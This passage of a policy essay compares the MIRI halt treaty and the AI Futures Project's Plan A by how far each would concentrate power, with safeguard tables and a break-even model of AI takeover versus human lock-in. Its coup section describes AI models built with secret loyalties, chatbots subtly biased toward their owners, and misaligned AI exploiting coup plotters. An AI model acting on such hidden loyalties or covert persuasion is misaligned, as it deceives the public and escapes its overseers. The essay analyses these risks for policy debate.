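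The AI Futures Project replies that the American president already has such powers, since he can at any time take over an AI company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to cut off its income. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) partly supports this. The paper says the act, read literally, might let a president take so much of the country's computing power for a government project that nobody else could train frontier models. But it adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

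The Defense Production Act shows how long emergency powers can last. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War and has renewed it more than 50 times. A member of the AI Futures Project later conceded that Plan A would give governments a larger role in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

Thane thinks that only Plan S, a shutdown of frontier AI development, could avoid the problem, and Plan A's author partly agrees. But the MIRI agreement, which is close to Plan S, shows that a shutdown has a Plan X* too. Its Technical Body can allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities such as medical technology and safety tests, if the Director-General considers them safe and neither the United States nor China objects. If both governments wanted better models for their intelligence agencies, they could appoint a Director-General willing to exempt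 them, while the ban still applied to everyone else. This is unlikely while they distrust each other, since each would be helping its rival to spy, but that distrust might fade over a halt of several decades.

### How the MIRI agreement would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt. Scientists would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, as well as a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. World leaders might also require solutions to unemployment, concentration of power and instability between countries.

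These conditions appear in the paper's explanation of the plan, not in the articles of the treaty, which has unlimited duration. The Executive Council would decide whether they had been met, and its consensus rule would let either government block the decision. The conference of all members, held every three years, could only advise.

Each extra condition for ending a halt makes an early end less likely. If four conditions each had an independent 70% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all four would be 24%. With eight conditions, it would be about 6%. Real conditions would not be independent, since a world that had solved alignment might also be better at preventing misuse. Still, a government that wanted to keep the halt could point to any condition that remained unmet.

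The first condition also raises a technical problem. Researchers could test alignment methods only on the weaker models the treaty allows, so their successes might not convince people who worry about much stronger systems. Carlsmith says the most extreme forms of restraint can fail to make room for the alignment research they are supposed to provide time for. But he also fears that a regime that supports such research and approves further progress will concentrate more power than one that only forbids progress. Ending the halt carefully might therefore require a stronger authority than maintaining it.

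Some companies, officials and governments would benefit from prolonging the slowdown, whatever the evidence on safety. The companies with the best existing models would not have to compete with better ones. Officials would have a personal reason for caution, because voters would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would rarely blame them for delaying the discovery of a cure. If the United States still had most of the world's chips, China might expect to lose a new race, and could veto a restart even after scientists had agreed it was safe.

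Delay would also have powerful opponents. Leading companies would want to sell better models, and patients would want better medicine. A superpower that lost patience could leave the treaty and accept the consequences. According to a comment on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, the main case against a total ban is the belief that it could not last for millennia. Once the ban ended, the world would have to choose again among the plans it had put off. But the domestic powers might outlast the treaty. If the United States and China stopped cooperating, neither would have to repeal its laws on monitoring researchers or remove the equipment from its data centres.

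### Who would want Plan A's pause to continue

Plan A has a clearer timetable, with a target of 2040 for superintelligence. But its pause at the level of top human experts can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so it could last beyond 2040.

The governments of the Consortium would decide when to end the pause through the same bargaining that settles their other disputes. A country that tried to end it alone would risk losing its data centres, so the United States and China could each prolong it. That protects everyone from a reckless government, but it also lets either country demand concessions in return for its consent. For example, China could demand more chips in return for agreeing to continue.

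Most citizens might also prefer to wait. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Krier mentions a citizens' dividend from compute permits of $1 million a year per American. For about 340 million people, that would total $340 trillion a year, more than ten times the size of the American economy in 2025.

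Because the permits limit compute rather than how capable AI may be, governments could end the pause and keep paying the dividend. But ending the pause would require voters who already had everything they needed to take a chance on a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. Their good reasons to wait would make it hard to tell when caution had become an excuse. A government that paid nearly everyone's income could also threaten to reduce it, and people without jobs could not strike in response.

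### Safeguards in the texts and safeguards only suggested

| Safeguard | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | 30 days for emergency changes; none for the agreement | A target year, but the pause can continue |
| Narrow mandate | Numerical limits, which officials can change | Rules mainly for large data centres; governments negotiate what to ban |
| Divided oversight | The United States and China each have a veto and make their own checks | Governments inspect one another |
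| Transparency | A public statement for each use of force; little else has to be public | A public archive of research |
| Judicial review | None; the Council settles disputes | An appendix suggests it |

Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards against abuse of power within countries, but only as options for national governments. The treaty's articles deal mainly with countries' obligations to one another.

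**Sunset clauses** would be risky for the cap on training, because governments and companies could prepare to race as soon as it expired. They would work better for the most intrusive powers. The powers to interview researchers and access AI traffic could expire every three years unless national legislatures voted to renew them, while the cap stayed in place. The phone-records case suggests that officials should also have to publish how they have used a power before legislatures vote on renewing it.

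**Narrow mandates** work only if they are worded precisely. The US government interpreted the word "relevant" to cover nearly every phone call in the country, but nobody can reinterpret a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI agreement sets numerical limits on training, but its definition of AI is broad, and Scher and colleagues admit that it might need further work to exclude things like spellcheckers. Officials can also change the numerical limits, so a firm mandate would need a minimum that they could not go below without a vote of all members.

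**Divided oversight** is the best developed of the five, and it mostly protects governments from each other. American inspectors would look for hidden Chinese chips, but they wouldn't check whether Chinese police had used an inspection to find dissidents. The 2015 US law that ended bulk collection of phone records suggests a way to represent citizens. It let the secret surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. A national agency that inspected AI traffic could be required to face similar opposing lawyers.

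Transparency is Plan A's main defence, and it would help outsiders judge whether a ban on a training method made sense. But it covers the work of AI companies much better than that of the agencies watching them. Krier quotes the plan as promising that the public in both countries will be able to see what regulators do and why, and asks whether its authors know how the Chinese state works. Their reply doesn't answer the question. Even in a democracy, the public would need regular figures on how many records officials had opened, and why.

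**Judicial review** is the weakest safeguard. According to Krier, a Plan A appendix only suggests that it "might be helpful" to let courts act as a "backstop" when a regulator does a bad job. Such a backstop would do little in China. The MIRI draft agreement takes much of its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits the provision encouraging countries to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice. Restoring that provision would give smaller countries a judge from outside the Council, though the court can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority.

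People inside the system might do more to stop abuse than any of these safeguards. Judges and congressional committees let the phone-records programme continue for seven years before a leak exposed it. The MIRI agreement protects whistleblowers who report hidden chips, forbidden research or other violations of the treaty. But it does not clearly protect an official who reveals that the police are using chip inspections against the government's critics, because such use might not violate the treaty.

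## Whether the alternative concentrates power more

Neither plan firmly protects people from the governments that would run it, and both teams partly admit this. But they argue that without a slowdown, power would end up in far fewer hands. If they are right, even someone who mainly fears tyranny should prefer a flawed slowdown to no slowdown.

### Who would control a superintelligence

Scher and colleagues expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build the first superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. They could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and few existing institutions could stop them from making it permanent. A halt would give governments time to build better institutions first.

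The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* similarly predicts that a tiny group, or possibly one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI systems would offer this group options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and continue anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive.

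In a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, one to three companies take over most of the world's jobs and decide in secret what their AI systems value. Governments then have less reason to care about citizens who no longer produce anything. Voters rely on chatbots that may lean slightly towards their owners' interests, and eventually superintelligences command armies of robots. The leading companies would also have a strong motive to crush their competitors, who would otherwise catch up.

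Even a slight bias in the chatbots could be enough to swing an election. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than two percentage points each in 2024, so one voter in a hundred switching sides in those states would have changed the election result. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* cites a UK government study in which AI models persuaded people better than expert canvassers did, though the study doesn't show that a hidden bias would work as well as open argument.

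The prediction of one to ten people depends on how fast AI research accelerates. The leading developers are now months apart, so at the usual pace nobody could keep a monopoly for long. But if AI made research ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead could make two and a half years of progress before its rival reached the same starting point. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who expects that automation to happen slowly, or at several companies at once, has much less reason to expect a monopoly.

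The prediction also assumes that somebody can control the superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. The reply is therefore mainly for readers less worried about alignment than MIRI is, and MIRI's own case for a halt does not depend on it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove the need for such cooperation.

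A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that take orders from no one else. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally until the army and government relied on them. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack an opponent's defences. The paper considers heads of state and military officers as well as company executives, so it supports the fear of an AI race without suggesting that governments can be trusted with powerful AI.

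Power could also shift without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a country that still holds elections, but where the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Extreme power concentration* considers some of the mechanisms behind such outcomes "decently likely", including the replacement of human workers and research feedback loops that give a few developers a big lead. These are arguments about mechanisms, and since nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, any probability for one is a guess.

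The MIRI agreement would make all these routes harder while it lasted, because AI would stay too weak to replace an army or a civil service. Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts. It would reduce exclusive access by bringing more companies to the frontier, and published training methods would make secret loyalties easier to find. But publishing them would not help against a president who openly staffed the police with obedient AI systems, since there would be no secret loyalty to find.

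Kokotajlo does not claim to have solved this. He told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that he didn't think full transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers to help voters notice when they are losing power, and limits on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. He also counts the citizens' dividend as a check, since it spreads wealth more widely. Hadshar's scenario is a reason to doubt that the dividend would be a check, because its voters are rich but have almost no influence.

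Other technologies could limit power or concentrate it. In Plan A's scenario, reliable lie detectors exist by the mid-2030s, and voters use them to test politicians. Kokotajlo acknowledges that leaders could instead use them on their subordinates to find potential whistleblowers. He opposes banning them because a secret military project might build them anyway, and then only the powerful would have them.

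Kokotajlo also hopes that AI can replace some government surveillance. An AI auditor would examine someone's data where it is stored, answer a single question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. Rodriguez worried that a would-be dictator would find a way around the limits. Kokotajlo answered that governments already collect a great deal of data and that he only wants to restrict what they do with it. The same tool could also check whether someone had attended a protest, so its value depends on who chooses the questions and whether anyone can refuse them.

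He expects power to be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his group describes, especially the default, but does not promise that it will be less concentrated than today. He is less confident about the comparison with Plan S, and he accepts that a shutdown would avoid much of the upheaval.

### Krier's objection and the reply

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks this comparison overlooks the dangers of government power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as writing that the machinery of the state, more often than commerce, made the horrors of the past possible. Plan A would give governments network taps and a way to shut down 90% of training compute. In his view, moving power from companies to governments does not solve the problem. He would rather let societies adapt by trial and error and look for solutions among many competing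 institutions, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A has no central planner and would spread power across more companies and countries. It would also allow ten years of trial and error, whereas a race might allow a few months. The group says that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see it too.

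That answer works for research, which the public could examine, but not for customers' conversations, which the taps would show only to governments. In response to the claim that the president already has the necessary powers, a commenter pointed out that using them against an AI company would take a lot of political capital. Plan A would make this exceptional and risky step a routine part of administration.

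Krier is mostly right that states have been more dangerous than companies, though the East India Company conquered much of India with its own army. States were more dangerous largely because they had the soldiers and police. A company that owned millions of AI workers and robots would no longer depend on the state for force. Krier doubts that AI will transform the economy as fast as Plan A assumes, so he has less reason to fear such a company.

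The dispute depends on more than whether superintelligence is possible, though a Plan A co-author thinks almost everything in it follows from that question. One commenter firmly expected superintelligence and was sceptical of the plan partly for that reason. Krier, in a post quoted by thezvi, says reactions depend on whether people most fear AI systems taking over, companies taking over, or governments abusing their power.

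The adviser on US chip exports who rejected the comparison with uranium firmly opposes strict controls. The adviser argues that whoever ran them would have great power, because the controls would be severe and so much depends on computing. The adviser adds that introducing them while democracies are weakening would be especially dangerous and could lead to a permanent authoritarian society, a risk the adviser thinks is probably significantly greater than the one the controls would prevent. The essay gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how far this conclusion depends on a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover.

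Carlsmith finds it unclear whether a slowdown would concentrate power more or less on net. A slowdown could centralise AI development, but unrestrained development could also concentrate power. A slowdown might also give societies time to adapt their checks and balances. Even a government that did not fear misaligned AI might join a slowdown to stop a rival from seeking military supremacy. Carlsmith warns people who support a slowdown for the sake of alignment not to assume that it also helps prevent concentrated power.

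One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that the suspicion has some basis, because various past proposals from AI safety researchers would have concentrated power enormously to stop misaligned AI. The author considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans about as bad or worse, and says the group tried hard to make Plan A different.

A fair comparison would include the risks of both a slowdown and a race, but much of the argument compares one side's best case with the other's worst. The technologist Ramez Naam calls Plan A's proposals well-intentioned but profoundly authoritarian. thezvi replies that Naam is comparing the proposals with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Supporters of a slowdown can make the same mistake by comparing a treaty that works as written with a race that ends in dictatorship.

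### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose AI takeover and human lock-in (irreversible rule by a small group) are equally bad. Let *T* be the chance of AI takeover without the regime, and *L* the chance of human lock-in without the regime if AI does not take over. Let *T′* and *L′* be the same chances with the regime.

The chance of avoiding both disasters is (1 − *T*)(1 − *L*) without the regime and (1 − *T′*)(1 − *L′*) with it. The regime breaks even when these are equal, at a lock-in risk of:

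*L\** = 1 − (1 − *T*)(1 − *L*) / (1 − *T′*)

The inputs in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. Someone puts the risk of AI takeover at 30%, thinks the regime would halve it to 15%, and expects a 20% risk of lock-in without the regime. Without the regime, the chance of avoiding both is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%. With the regime, it is 0.85 × (1 − *L′*), where *L′* is the risk of lock-in under the regime. This equals 56% when *L′* is about 34%, so this person should support the regime even if it raises the risk of lock-in from 20% to 33%.

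A second person might put takeover risk at 5% and think the regime would halve it to 2.5%. If lock-in risk is 20% without the regime, the chance of avoiding both disasters by default is 76%. The regime improves on that only if lock-in risk stays below about 22%, so this person should oppose it if it would raise that risk to 25%. The two people could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about surveillance, treaties and governments.

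| Takeover risk without and with the regime | Break-even if default lock-in risk is 5% | Break-even if it is 20% | Break-even if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 2.5% | 7% | 22% | 51% |
| 30% and 15% | 22% | 34% | 59% |
| 60% and 30% | 46% | 54% | 71% |

Someone in the top row can accept hardly any increase in lock-in risk, whatever the default. To persuade such a person, Scher and Kokotajlo would have to show that a slowdown makes lock-in less likely, or at least barely more likely, and saying that the default is bad does not show this.

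A slowdown also postpones the dangers of superintelligence but may not remove them. The regime's total lock-in risk therefore includes both the chance that its own powers become permanent and the chance that somebody seizes power later, when developers build superintelligence. If the later risk is still 20%, the regime's own risk can be as high as 18% in the 30% case, but only 2.6% in the 5% case. If governments use the time to build better institutions and halve the later risk to 10%, those limits rise to 27% and 13%.

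The second person's limit rises about fivefold, so a regime could best win over people who doubt AI takeover by reducing the danger of human takeover. Plan A tries to do this with published research and more competitors. The MIRI agreement leaves this to governments, which might not do it.

People also disagree about whether lock-in and takeover are equally bad. The export adviser thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all, because it could involve vast suffering. Carlsmith notes that some people in AI safety doubt that such a tyranny could be remotely as bad as extinction, but he does not think this doubt justifies ignoring the risk. If lock-in is twice as bad as takeover, the break-even points fall from 34% to 25% and from 22% to 21%. If it is half as bad, they rise to 52% and 25%.

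The model treats the two disasters as separate, but one could lead to the other. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily have other humans keep it under control, which a misaligned AI could exploit. A regime that encouraged coups would then also raise the risk of AI takeover, and preventing coups would have a benefit that the formula leaves out.

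Many people are unsure which risk estimate to use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that he would oppose Plan A if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would lean towards it if he were confident that superintelligence will arrive around 2030, but is very uncertain between the two. Someone who gives equal weight to the 30% and 5% cases has an average takeover risk of 17.5%. If the regime halves that risk and the default lock-in risk is 20%, the regime breaks even when its own lock-in risk is about 28%.

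Buterin suggests that both camps should agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. Sceptics could accept this because they do not expect such events to happen. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines with little reaction. Unemployment might also rise too late to serve as a warning if a company automated its own research before it automated everyone else's work.

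### How much power each design concentrates

A regime's lock-in risk depends heavily on its design, and most of all on whether the people who can forbid dangerous AI also control the strongest AI.

| Design | Who controls the strongest AI | Who can stop development | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | Several competing companies | A government agency | Lowest, if courts and voters can check the agency |
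| Joint project | One organisation | The governments that run it | Very high, in the project's leaders |
| Dominance by one coalition | The coalition's companies and armed forces | The coalition | Highest over outsiders, who have no say |
| Full shutdown | Nobody gets anything stronger; owners keep existing models | The enforcing governments | Moderate at first, in inspectors and police, but it can grow |

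Carlsmith considers relying only on a regulator the least worrying option within a country. A regulator could still favour one company or punish another, but it would have no AI army of its own. Rival countries lack a neutral body that could do the same job, so Plan A relies on national regulators. Scher and colleagues think regulation would not be safe enough even within a country, because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

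A single joint project would end the race among its members, but its leaders would have exclusive access to the best AI, one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the United States could limit this danger in its own project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs or refuse AI systems wider permissions. Staff could trigger an emergency pause and raise objections anonymously through a representative. The project would also prepare for an attempted power grab by insiders.

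These rules would help only while the project's leaders still had to obey the law. A president with a loyal AI workforce might ignore the board, so the board would have to act before such a workforce existed. An international project would also have no parliament above it to give a board its authority, and the member governments would have to rely on one another.

**Dominance by one coalition.** Carlsmith's example is a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep key supplies from its rivals and gain military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. Amodei's proposal was not mainly about safety, but the same coalition could force everyone else to slow down.

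If a coalition of democracies gained military dominance through AI, people in China or Russia would live under limits set by governments they could not vote for, and nothing outside the coalition could restrain it. Carlsmith counts such dominance among his main worries even when a democracy holds it. Leaders could also use AI-powered weapons against their own citizens.

Under a **full shutdown**, which the MIRI agreement comes close to, nobody would get an army of superintelligences, so the main power would be the power to forbid. Buterin distinguishes designs that let any one of a few governments halt computing for everyone, including itself, from designs that let those governments cut off people they consider dangerous while exempting themselves. He thinks the second kind concentrates power far more, and he credits Plan A's mutually assured destruction of compute with being closer to the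 first. A shutdown that allowed secret government exemptions would move towards the second.

The political risk of a shutdown grows the longer it lasts, because officials would need to keep policing chips and research throughout. Suppose its emergency powers had a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent. If the risk from building superintelligence later stayed at 20%, the first person in the model could support the shutdown for about 19 years before it reached the break-even point, and the second for less than three.
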